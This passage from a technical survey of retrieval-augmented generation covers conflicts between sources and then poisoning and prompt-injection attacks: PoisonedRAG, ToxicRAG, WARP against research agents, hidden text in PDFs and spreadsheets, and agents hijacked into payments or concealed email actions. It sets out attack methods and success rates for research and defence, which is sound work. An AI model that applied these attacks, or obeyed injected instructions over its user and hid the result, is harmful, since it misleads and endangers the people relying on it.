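Here $E_j$ is the entropy of the scores on that criterion, which is 1 when all documents score the same and lower when they differ. Suppose two documents score 0.9 and 0.3 on authority and tie on every other criterion. Their shares of the total authority score are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.81. The other criteria all have an entropy of 1, so authority receives all the weight and the system prefers the first document.

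The weights therefore depend on how much the documents differ on a criterion, not on how well that criterion predicts the truth. On 200 factual conflicts that people had judged, the system chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that simply picked a source.

On AmbigQA, the full system answered 65.8% of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46.8% for ordinary retrieval. Most of this gain doesn't require the classifier or the weights, since the same model scored 60.5% when given a single prompt to find the conflict, name its type and resolve it. The language model that judged the answers also seems to have scored the system's answers slightly higher for their structure, since removing their annotations lowered the system's scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

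Separate rules for each type of conflict seem to help. On a set of conflicts that the researchers created, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 63.5% when the system treated every conflict as a factual contradiction. But the classifier identified the type correctly only 74.3% of the time on that set and 65.7% on AmbigQA, and when it is wrong, the system applies the wrong rule.

### Comparing claims step by step

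*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflicts between a passage and the model's parametric memory. The model first generates relevant information from its memory, then compares this with the passage. If the comparison is too complex, the model splits it into smaller ones, such as whether the dates match and whether the places match. It continues until it can answer the question or reaches a step limit.

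ConflictBank, one of the tests used to evaluate Micro-Act, contains multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading passage. GPT-4o chose the correct answer only 5.4% of the time when it answered directly. The best earlier method, which has the model write out relevant knowledge before answering, reached 15.4%, and Micro-Act reached 22.3%. In an ablation test, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on every type of conflict when Micro-Act did not split the comparisons. A GPT-4o query cost about $0.008 more with Micro-Act than with the best earlier method, and Micro-Act reduced accuracy by less than 2% when there was no conflict.

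Huo and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes invent reasons why both sides could be right, which they call over-rationalization. GPT-4o did this more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This is a mistake on ConflictBank, because the passage is false by design. But with Larkfield's two revenue totals, a model would be right to look for a way to reconcile them. It would then need to check whether its explanation, such as a different financial year, is true.

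One Micro-Act example asked what position Paul Eugène Gillon holds or held. The passage placed him in Norway in 2010, while the model's stored knowledge identified him as a French politician. Micro-Act led the model to the correct answer, but partly on the grounds that most of the evidence pointed to France and that an appointment dating from 2010 would be unusually long. These reasons are weak and could support a false answer to another question.

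Micro-Act and ConflictRAG also take opposite approaches to parametric memory. When ConflictRAG detects that the model's remembered answer differs from the retrieved evidence, it uses the evidence. That rule would fail almost every time on ConflictBank, while relying on memory would often fail on questions about recent events. The two methods' scores can't show which is better, because the tests reward different choices.

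### Making the conflict visible

A system can also reveal a conflict instead of resolving it without showing it. *Seeing through the Conflict* describes a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution, which calculates three numbers for each question and passage. They estimate how closely the two match in topic, whether they are factually consistent, and whether the model could answer from memory. The system adds these signals to the model's input. They make the process easier for a developer to inspect, but the user sees the conflict only if the developer displays it.

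When the third number was below 0.3, the model replaced its remembered answer with the passage's answer about 42% of the time, compared with only 4% when it was above 0.7. Keeping confident answers is sensible if they are more often correct, but a model can be confident about a fact that has since changed.

Ye and colleagues report that their method made misleading passages 29.3 percentage points less likely to override a correct answer. In their results table, lower values on the measure of such overrides are labelled as better, but for Llama-3-8B on one dataset the value rises from 19.5 with an ordinary prompt to 61.9 with their method, so either the label or the claim must be wrong. Their result on Natural Questions is easier to interpret. With one web page as context, the same model answered 54.8% of questions correctly using their method, compared with 51.2% using Astute RAG.

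Liu and colleagues show the conflict to the model after it has written an answer. Their software compares the answer with each retrieved document, reports which documents support it and which contradict it, and asks the model to answer again. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0% with the check, but only to 86.8% when it was just instructed to weigh the evidence carefully. Three other models gained 1.0 to 2.4 points with the check.

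For Gemini, the software found conflicts behind 50 wrong answers and 171 correct ones. After the feedback, the model corrected 37 of the wrong answers and changed 5 of the correct ones to wrong answers. The feedback can also show that sources use different definitions. One model named the University of Phoenix as the biggest university "in the country". After feedback that some documents counted online students and others counted only students on campus, the model switched to the correct option, that the answer depends on the country.

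A good explanation of a conflict could help a user even when the system can't resolve it. But Luo and colleagues found that current models often don't mention conflicts they have detected, so developers can't assume the sources agree just because an answer doesn't mention a conflict.

### Artificial and real contradictions

Most of these experiments use contradictions that researchers created so that they know which passage is false. Such contradictions may be easier to spot than real ones, because the two passages can differ by only one name, whereas real sources also differ in wording, date, definition and level of detail.

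Luo and colleagues' results support this. FaithEval's blatant falsehoods misled the models far less often than plausible documents on psychology did. ConflictRAG's classifier also did better on conflicts that the researchers had inserted (an F1 of 88.7%) than on AmbigQA (83.4%), where the documents naturally offer different answers. A language model wrote the false evidence in ConflictQA, the dataset by Xie and colleagues, although Wang, Li and colleagues describe the dataset as naturally occurring.

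Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a claim and a set of documents and asked whether the documents conflicted over the claim. The model recognised 88 to 94% of the conflicts in three sets with altered or false text. It recognised 93.5% of those in real web pages on contested questions, but only 84.2% of those between documents about different things with the same name. It also reported a conflict in 16.5% of the web cases that had none, compared with at most 6.3% for the artificial sets. Some of these errors may be due to incorrect labels, which accounted for 28 of the 50 errors that the researchers examined across all the sets.

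All these tests also give the model the relevant documents. Finding contradictions in a whole encyclopedia is harder, and Semnani and colleagues' search agent had weak results when it looked for them in Wikipedia.

### Why no single rule works

The simple rule of always trusting the newest source resolves only some conflicts between passages. It works for the number of visitors to the space station but can fail for a question about the past, such as who was president of Peru in December 2018, because the newest page may name a later president. It also can't settle a difference of opinion, since the latest article on fasting is not necessarily the best. Even for current facts, a page published yesterday can repeat a figure from five years ago, and an attacker can put a recent date on a false page.

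Following the majority fails when many sources share the same mistake. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned. The model changed its answer after feedback that several seemingly authoritative documents described chewing it as illegal. Following the majority can also leave out a correct answer, as it would for the less famous Michael Jordan if most sources were about the more famous one.

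Choosing the most authoritative source fails when equally authoritative sources disagree. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of two official guidelines on vitamin D, one from 2010 that recommends 400 units and one from 2020 that recommends 600 to 800. Here the date matters more than the authority. Choosing by authority can also fail when the most authoritative source doesn't match the question. Larkfield's own accounts are a better authority on its revenue than a newspaper, but they cover the year to June, so a system that preferred them would give the wrong figure for calendar 2024.

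When sources give the same amount in different units, the figures need to be converted before they are compared, because neither source is wrong. With Larkfield's $438 million and €405.6 million, a rule that picks one source discards the other, which confirms it, and a neutral summary of both "views" wrongly implies that the sources disagree.

ConflictRAG has no category for this case. Its classifier might treat the two amounts as a factual contradiction and rank the sources by credibility. A debate or a step-by-step comparison could show that the amounts match, but only if the passages still include the currency and the period.

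## Experiments with false documents planted in a retrieval corpus

In the experiments on conflicting passages, researchers gave the false passage directly to the model. An attacker has to get a false text into the corpus and then have the retriever select it. To measure how often this works, researchers add false texts to a large collection, leave the retriever and the language model unchanged, and count the questions on which the system gives the answer they chose.

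### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

Experiments with planted documents start from a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacker may want the system to promote a product, decline to answer or give a particular false answer, for example that Larkfield's revenue for the year to June 2024 was $512 million instead of $412 million. An attacker can plant a document by editing a wiki, posting in a forum, publishing a website that search engines will index or, as an employee, uploading a file to the company's collection. Some attackers know the exact question users will ask, while others know only the topic. Some can also inspect the retriever, because its developer has published the parameters.

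*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025) sets out a threat model that several later studies adopt or modify. The attacker picks a set of questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and can add a few texts per question to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in the white-box version of the attack but knows nothing about the retriever in the black-box version. As evidence that an attacker could realistically add texts to a corpus, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

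An earlier attack targeted only the retriever. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) added up to 500 passages to a corpus, less than 0.02% of its size, and tried to get them into the top results for as many questions as possible. They succeeded more than half the time even against retrievers trained on labelled examples, which were harder to attack. The same passages also worked in collections on other subjects, such as financial documents and online forums. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that this attacker needs a complete set of training questions but doesn't need to know which questions users will ask later.

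To succeed, a planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer. One attack used passages that were meaningless strings of characters. When Zou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, these passages filled 99% of the places in the search results but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that each planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top *k* passages for the question. The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's answer when given only this text. The second condition is stricter than necessary, since the model will usually see other passages too, but a text that can't mislead the model by itself is unlikely to do so next to genuine passages.

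The two conditions can conflict. A text worded to match the question as closely as possible may contain no claim, while a persuasive false account may differ too much from the question to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore composed each text from two parts, one for each condition. They also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and a retriever that returned five passages.

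| Planted texts | Share of the five places they filled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part meant for the retriever | 100% | 3% |
| Only the part meant for the language model | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended output. If $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the targeted questions, $r_i$ is the attacker's answer to question $x_i$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the genuine corpus and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts, then

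$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(x_i;\ \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma) = r_i\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and as 0 otherwise.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, including text meant for the retriever made no difference. Planted texts containing only the false account took 99% of the retrieval places and succeeded every time, probably because a planted text can address the whole question, whereas no single genuine passage answers it. For questions like these, an ordinary false article could mislead a RAG system even if its author knew nothing about retrieval.

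### Five texts among millions

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three standard sets, with five planted texts for each question. The table shows the black-box results for two of the eight language models.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the corpus | Places filled by planted texts | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
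| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 92% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight models. Zou and colleagues then repeated the attack on the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into 21 million passages as in Lewis and colleagues' work, and it succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

On Natural Questions, five texts are fewer than two in every million. That proportion hardly matters, because the model never reads the corpus. It reads five passages, and a planted text competes only with the best genuine ones. Write $s(x, p)$ for the score that the retriever gives passage *p* for question *x*, and $s_k(x)$ for the *k*-th highest score among the genuine passages. A single planted text reaches the model if

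$$s(x, p) > s_k(x)$$

Adding six million passages on other subjects leaves $s_k(x)$ unchanged. If only three passages in a corpus cover Larkfield's 2024 revenue, a retriever that returns five fills the last two places with less relevant passages, and a planted text on that revenue only has to outscore one of them. To fill all five places, the planted texts must all outscore the best genuine passage, $s_1(x)$, and the shares in the table show that they usually did.

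Zou and colleagues also measured how the success rate depends on the number of planted texts among the five that the model reads.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one of the five retrieved texts was false and the other four were genuine, the attack succeeded about half the time. The genuine texts may not all have contained the answer, since a retriever returns five passages however many are useful. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70 to 83% of these questions correctly. Retrieving far more passages dilutes the planted ones but doesn't remove their influence. When the model read 50 passages per question on HotpotQA, about five of them false, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

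More elaborate systems were somewhat harder to mislead. The attack succeeded on 73 to 87% of questions against Self-RAG and CRAG. CRAG checks whether retrieved passages are relevant before using them, but this does little against a text written to be relevant. The rate was 52 to 72% against an agent that searched in several steps, possibly because the agent wrote its own search queries instead of using the user's question.

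Some of these figures are slightly too high because the software counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. For example, it counted a GPT-4 response saying that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

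The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks accuracy on a sample of ordinary questions would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

### From five documents to one

Later attacks require fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' figures for a single planted text don't refute this, because they don't show how many of the other four passages contained the correct answer. The 2025 paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted document per question. The document describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current.

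*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that also plants one document but supports the false answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority. The attack remains effective on questions that take several steps to answer. According to the paper, its tests mainly use public sources such as Wikipedia, so the results may not carry over to private collections with strict access controls.

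In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant a document that says the correct answer used to be accepted, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claims that several institutions now agree on a new, false answer. A model that follows such a document applies a sensible rule, preferring the latest source, to false information.

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks using 100 questions from each of three sets, with one planted document per question. The ranges cover four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The CorruptRAG figures are for the version in which a language model rewrites the planted document to sound less like a template.

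| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Lu and colleagues tested these attacks on small indexes rather than on millions of texts. They indexed only the genuine passages that the question sets list as relevant to the 100 questions, which came to 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They added all 100 planted documents to the same index, so these made up nearly half of it for Natural Questions and a third for HotpotQA. Natural Questions had little more than one genuine passage per question, so the retriever was almost certain to return planted documents, and it did so for every question.

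The MS-MARCO results are more informative because planted documents made up only about 1% of that index. The retriever returned a planted document for 66% of the questions, and ToxicRAG succeeded on 61 to 63%. This suggests that a planted document changed the answer most of the time when it was retrieved, although the 66% also counts planted documents written for other questions. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues increased the index to as many as 100,000 genuine documents, still only about a fiftieth of the full corpus, and found that ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of a simpler version of CorruptRAG.

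The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. ToxicRAG beat the best competing attack by at most 11 percentage points, but its success rate on Natural Questions was 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later test that reportedly used the same language model, retriever and number of passages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each result comes from a single run and that the attacks may not have faced identical questions. The gap between PoisonedRAG and the other three attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA is large enough to be credible, and it supports the narrower conclusion that the content of a single document matters a great deal. PoisonedRAG's documents ranked first in the search results more often than ToxicRAG's but misled the models less often.

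### Which design choices matter

The operator of a retrieval-augmented system chooses the retriever, the number of passages it returns and the language model. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices in every combination, 432 in all. The experiments used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with a false passage planted for each question. The retriever was BM25, a dense retriever or one that follows links between related documents, and it returned two, three or five passages. The generator was Meta's Llama 4 Scout or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

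The experiments also varied the number of databases. Some systems had one database, which contained the planted passages. Others had two copies of the same collection, with the planted passages in one copy or in both. A regression estimated how much each choice changed the attack success rate, averaged over the other choices.

| Change | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points |
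| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −14.3 points |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −7.3 points |
| Planted passages in two databases instead of one | +6.2 points |
| Two databases instead of one | −4.4 points |

Adding a clean copy of the database lowers the attack's success rate by 4.4 points, because each genuine passage gets a second chance to be retrieved. If the attacker can also write to the copy, the last two effects apply together, and the estimates add up to a success rate 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database.

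Each response in this experiment was correct, misled or a refusal, so when the attack succeeded less often, correct answers or refusals had to increase. The dense retriever raised correct answers by 9.8 points and lowered refusals by 2.5. The graph-based retriever reduced the attack's success by about twice as much, but more than half of that reduction came from refusals, which rose by 7.8 points, while correct answers rose by 6.5. Among the language models, gpt-oss-120b was misled more often than Llama 4 Scout, with a rate of correct answers 8.8 points lower and a refusal rate 8.0 points lower.

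Refusing to answer is usually better than giving a false answer, but it would suit an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering. None of the attacks here had that goal, and none of the experiments counted a refusal as a successful attack. A system tuned to decline whenever its sources conflict would resist the attacks in the table above, but an attacker might easily stop it from answering by planting a single contradictory document.

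Retrieving five passages instead of two made the planted passage 9.2 points more likely to be among them, but also gave it more genuine passages to compete with. The overall effect on the attack's success was too small to be among the five largest effects. Zou and colleagues found the opposite pattern because their five planted texts already filled the first five places, so any further passages were genuine and weakened the attack. How the software split the documents made little difference to any result, though Pereira and colleagues tried only passages of 512 and 768 tokens.

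The result for BM25 depends on the attack. The planted passages repeated words from the question, and BM25 ranks passages higher when they do. An attacker who expected a dense retriever could tailor the passages to it instead, and Zou and colleagues' texts filled 89 to 100% of the places in the search results when the system used only dense retrievers. The benefit of the other retrievers also varied by question set. It was clear on MS-MARCO, but on HotpotQA the system retrieved a planted passage for nearly every question once it returned five passages.

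The graph-based retriever in this study searched documents, so the results don't show what happens when someone plants a false entry in a knowledge graph. Such an entry might be especially influential, since Qwen3-8B seemed to rely much more on a graph than on text when the two conflicted. But an attacker would still have to get the entry into the graph and make the system retrieve it.

### Research agents and public forums

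The experiments described so far assume that the attacker can write to the corpus. Anyone can easily add content to the open web, but nobody can guarantee that a search engine will return a particular page. The results are even harder to predict with a deep-research agent, because it breaks a question into many searches whose wording changes from one run to the next. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov investigated whether an attacker could reach such agents by adding text to pages the agents already read (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026).

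They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. The same pages also kept returning. For a set *Q* of questions on one topic, Zhang and colleagues define the recurrence of a page *u* as

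$$\rho(u; Q) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ for which the agent retrieves } u}{\text{number of questions in } Q}$$

In at least 10 of the 11 topics, the same agent retrieved one user-written page for two or more questions. One YouTube video turned up for 11 questions about comparing products. An attacker who alters such a page doesn't need to know how a user will phrase the question or what the agent will search for.

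Zhang and colleagues called their attack WARP and simulated it without changing the live web. Their software waited until the search engine returned one of the chosen pages, then added about 13 words promoting a fictional product, business or service to the short snippet that accompanied the result. If the search engine didn't return the page, nothing happened. The probability that a report names the fictional product is therefore the product of two others:

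$$\Pr(\text{named}) = \Pr(\text{returned}) \times \Pr(\text{named} \mid \text{returned})$$

For Co-STORM with one altered page, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The table shows the results for all three agents.

| Agent | Pages altered | Altered text returned | Product named once returned | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
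| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

According to the paper's results, when one page was altered, 22 to 37% of all reports named the product, which is still high for one sentence in one forum thread. Among runs that retrieved the altered text, the share was 38 to 51%. The abstract gives this second range but describes it as the share of reports that cite the attacker's content. In one case, Co-STORM listed a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside real ones, described it as "highly recommended" and cited the altered Reddit page.

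The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM puts every retrieved snippet into its notes, so it cited the altered page every time the search engine returned it. OmniThink selects the pieces of text most similar to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the added sentences. Results also varied by topic. When the search engine returned the altered text, the agents named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest the model may be more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

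In a second test, the agents received complete Reddit threads instead of snippets. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads, so the false text made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved. When the agents retrieved this text, they still named the product in 30 to 53% of reports.

In a third test, on health, Zhang and colleagues took 460 questions from forums about supplements and similar substances, most of which American regulators haven't approved, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The search engine returned an altered page for 99 questions, and 46 reports (10%) named the compound. The rate was lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied, so a single page appeared in the results for fewer of them. Unlike someone following a restaurant tip, a reader who acts on such a report could come to harm.

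Promoting an invented product, such as a restaurant, is easier in one respect than replacing a known fact. Only the altered page mentions the restaurant, so nothing contradicts it, and a list of recommendations has room for another name. An attacker who wanted an agent to name a false president of Peru would have to overcome both the genuine pages and what the model learned in training.

An agent can also carry a false statement from one search to the next. *FORGE* (2026) argues that earlier attacks treat each retrieval as independent, whereas a deep-research agent uses its early findings to plan later searches. One planted document can then determine which questions the agent asks, and those questions can lead it to more planted documents. In the earlier example of the Peruvian president's predecessor, a planted document naming the wrong president would cause the agent to search for information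 about the wrong person next.

### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

Zou, Lu and their colleagues assume that the attacker knows the question. This is plausible for common questions, such as who runs a well-known company, but less so for the specific questions employees ask of a system that searches their company's files. The exact wording matters less. Zou and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 79 to 93% of questions when GPT-4 rephrased them after the texts were planted. In WARP, the attacker needs to know only the topic, but the researchers chose which pages to alter by looking at what each agent had retrieved for the test questions. A real attacker could do the same with an open-source agent, but would have to use citations or ordinary searches to guess what a commercial agent retrieves.

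WARP's snippet test also assumes that the search engine always selects the attacker's sentence for the snippet, a short extract. The researchers added their sentence to the snippet every time, but someone who posts a comment can't make the search engine choose it. The test with full threads avoids this assumption, and its overall rates were lower, with the product named in 18 to 31% of all runs when the attacker altered three pages.

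None of the simulations includes the step before retrieval, in which a false text has to stay online long enough for a search engine to index it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many planted comments moderators would remove. If moderators removed half of them in time (an invented figure), the 31% for Co-STORM with one altered page would fall to about 15%. An attacker could post again or choose a forum with fewer moderators. To attack a private collection, someone must first add a document to it, which an outsider may have no way to do.

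The measures can also overstate the harm. In WARP, a report counts as a success if it contains the product's name, even if it warns readers about the product. The question-answering tests used samples of 100 questions, so a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between the single-document attacks.

Most of the language models in these tests are old or small. Zou and colleagues used PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, Lu and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and all three WARP agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may follow false documents less often, but those that Luo and colleagues tested still usually followed plausible ones. In a simple pipeline, retrieval doesn't depend on the generator, so a better language model doesn't make a planted document less likely to be retrieved.

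For commercial research agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations, because testing the attack would have meant publishing false content on the real web. Across the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research, or three citations in total. OpenAI's agent may rarely read such pages, or it may read them without citing them, in which case a planted sentence could still influence a report and the reader would have no link to its source. The simulations covered only text, so the study did not test false claims in speech or images. On YouTube pages, the agents read the titles, descriptions and comments but not the videos.

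## Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved content

A planted document can give the model an instruction, such as to leave a company out of a comparison or forward a file, without containing a false statement. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes documents that serve as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. A document that gives Larkfield's revenue as $512 million can mislead only people who ask about that revenue, whereas one that tells the model to recommend a certain supplier can affect any question for which the system retrieves it. Comparing sources would not expose the instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Conversely, as Xu and colleagues point out, software that detects injected instructions does not by itself stop corpus poisoning.

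### Instructions and data in one stream

The attack is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and the model treats the parts differently only because of its training. Standard language models lack the barrier available in conventional databases, where a programmer can send a query and the user's data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command.

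Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the problem and named it indirect prompt injection. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page influenced it even when the user couldn't see them. Attackers could sometimes give the model only a goal, and it might then run further searches to find support for an injected claim. These were qualitative demonstrations on early systems, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

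In a RAG system, the injected text must also reach the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) divides the attack into retrieval, reranking and generation, and assumes that the attacker edits an existing document. As with the WARP attack on research agents, the chances at each stage multiply. To use invented figures, if the text has a 60% chance of being retrieved, a 50% chance of surviving reranking and a 40% chance of being obeyed, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. The success rate would be 40% in an experiment that puts the injected text directly in front of the model. Editing a page that already ranks well helps the attacker, but this advantage can be lost when the system splits the page into passages. If the added text ends up in a passage of its own, that passage has to rank highly for the user's question without help from the rest of the page.

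### What people see and what software extracts

A person reading a document sees what a browser, a PDF viewer or Excel displays, while a language model often receives text that a parser has extracted from the underlying file. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, collects examples of this difference from earlier research. Comments in a web page's code are not displayed but remain in the raw text, and a PDF can contain text that is invisible on the page. In studies of academic peer review, hidden instructions changed the scores that language models gave.

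Larkfield's sources seemed to disagree because honest people had recorded its revenue in different ways. Here, people and software read different versions of the same file, and an attacker decides how the versions differ.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, compared the text that extraction programs take from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with the text a person sees. Li analysed the source code of widely used programs to find which parts of a file they could read, then placed marked text in those parts to see what came out. Across ten programs, Li found 19 kinds of location where at least one program extracted text that a person would not see, and 12 where at least one omitted visible text.

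Such a gap can mislead a model even if the file contains no instructions or hidden text. In one example, a budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but has a display format that divides it by a thousand, so a manager sees $1,000. An extraction program that ignores the format gives the model 1,000,000. An honest spreadsheet would normally have a heading showing that the figures are in thousands. Li tested five attacks that exploit such gaps on four chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and four coding agents. Every system was misled by at least one. The number-format attack misled seven of the eight in at least nine of ten trials.

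Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, studied the programs that load documents into RAG systems. They automated 19 ways of secretly inserting or obscuring content in Word, HTML and PDF files, and tried them on five popular loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure measures how often the manipulation survived loading, not how often a language model then acted on it. Castagnaro and colleagues also report high success rates against six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

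One remedy is to give the model only what a person would see. Li's program, Prism, takes about half a millisecond per document to work out from the file which text is visible and how Excel would display each number. When the file format doesn't settle this, Prism passes the case to slower software that renders the page. A model could instead read images of every page, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. For web pages, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injected content in RAG, includes an optional step that neutralises hidden and off-screen text before indexing.

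These filters can also remove content the user wants, such as the speaker notes in a presentation. They don't remove visible instructions, which may be enough for an attacker if nobody reads the document before the model does.

### From misleading text to harmful actions

The damage from an injected instruction depends on what the system can do, but even a system that only writes text can mislead people who rely on it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models that produce compliance paperwork from source documents. Instructions embedded in those documents succeeded 57.0% of the time on average. The rate was 73.2% when the researchers appended the instructions to the prompt, which an outsider who can only plant documents cannot do. Attempts to falsify the paperwork worked most often, while attempts to override the task worked least often, at 37% when embedded in a document.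 A person who checks the paperwork against the visible source might catch a falsified value before it does harm.

An agent with access to email, payments or code can carry out the attacker's instruction itself. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant that can read and send email could leak private data, or pass the injected text on to other people's assistants like a computer worm.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two tests by the security company Zscaler, which had found a fraudulent website with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a worthless licence key for $3. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with each of 26 language models, and four made the payment. In the second test, two models classified a fake cryptocurrency site as genuine, but none did when they could compare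 it with the real site. Zscaler sells security products, so independent replication would be useful.

The user may not notice that an agent has acted for someone else. In one scenario from a public competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

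### How often agents follow injected instructions

That competition is one of the largest tests of such attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and did not reveal this in its reply to the user.

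Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, for instance to handle email or shopping (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer's graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). These rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. Participants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

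Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the rates average over participants of very different skill, and a few people contributed a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, so an expert with the same information could probably achieve a higher rate.

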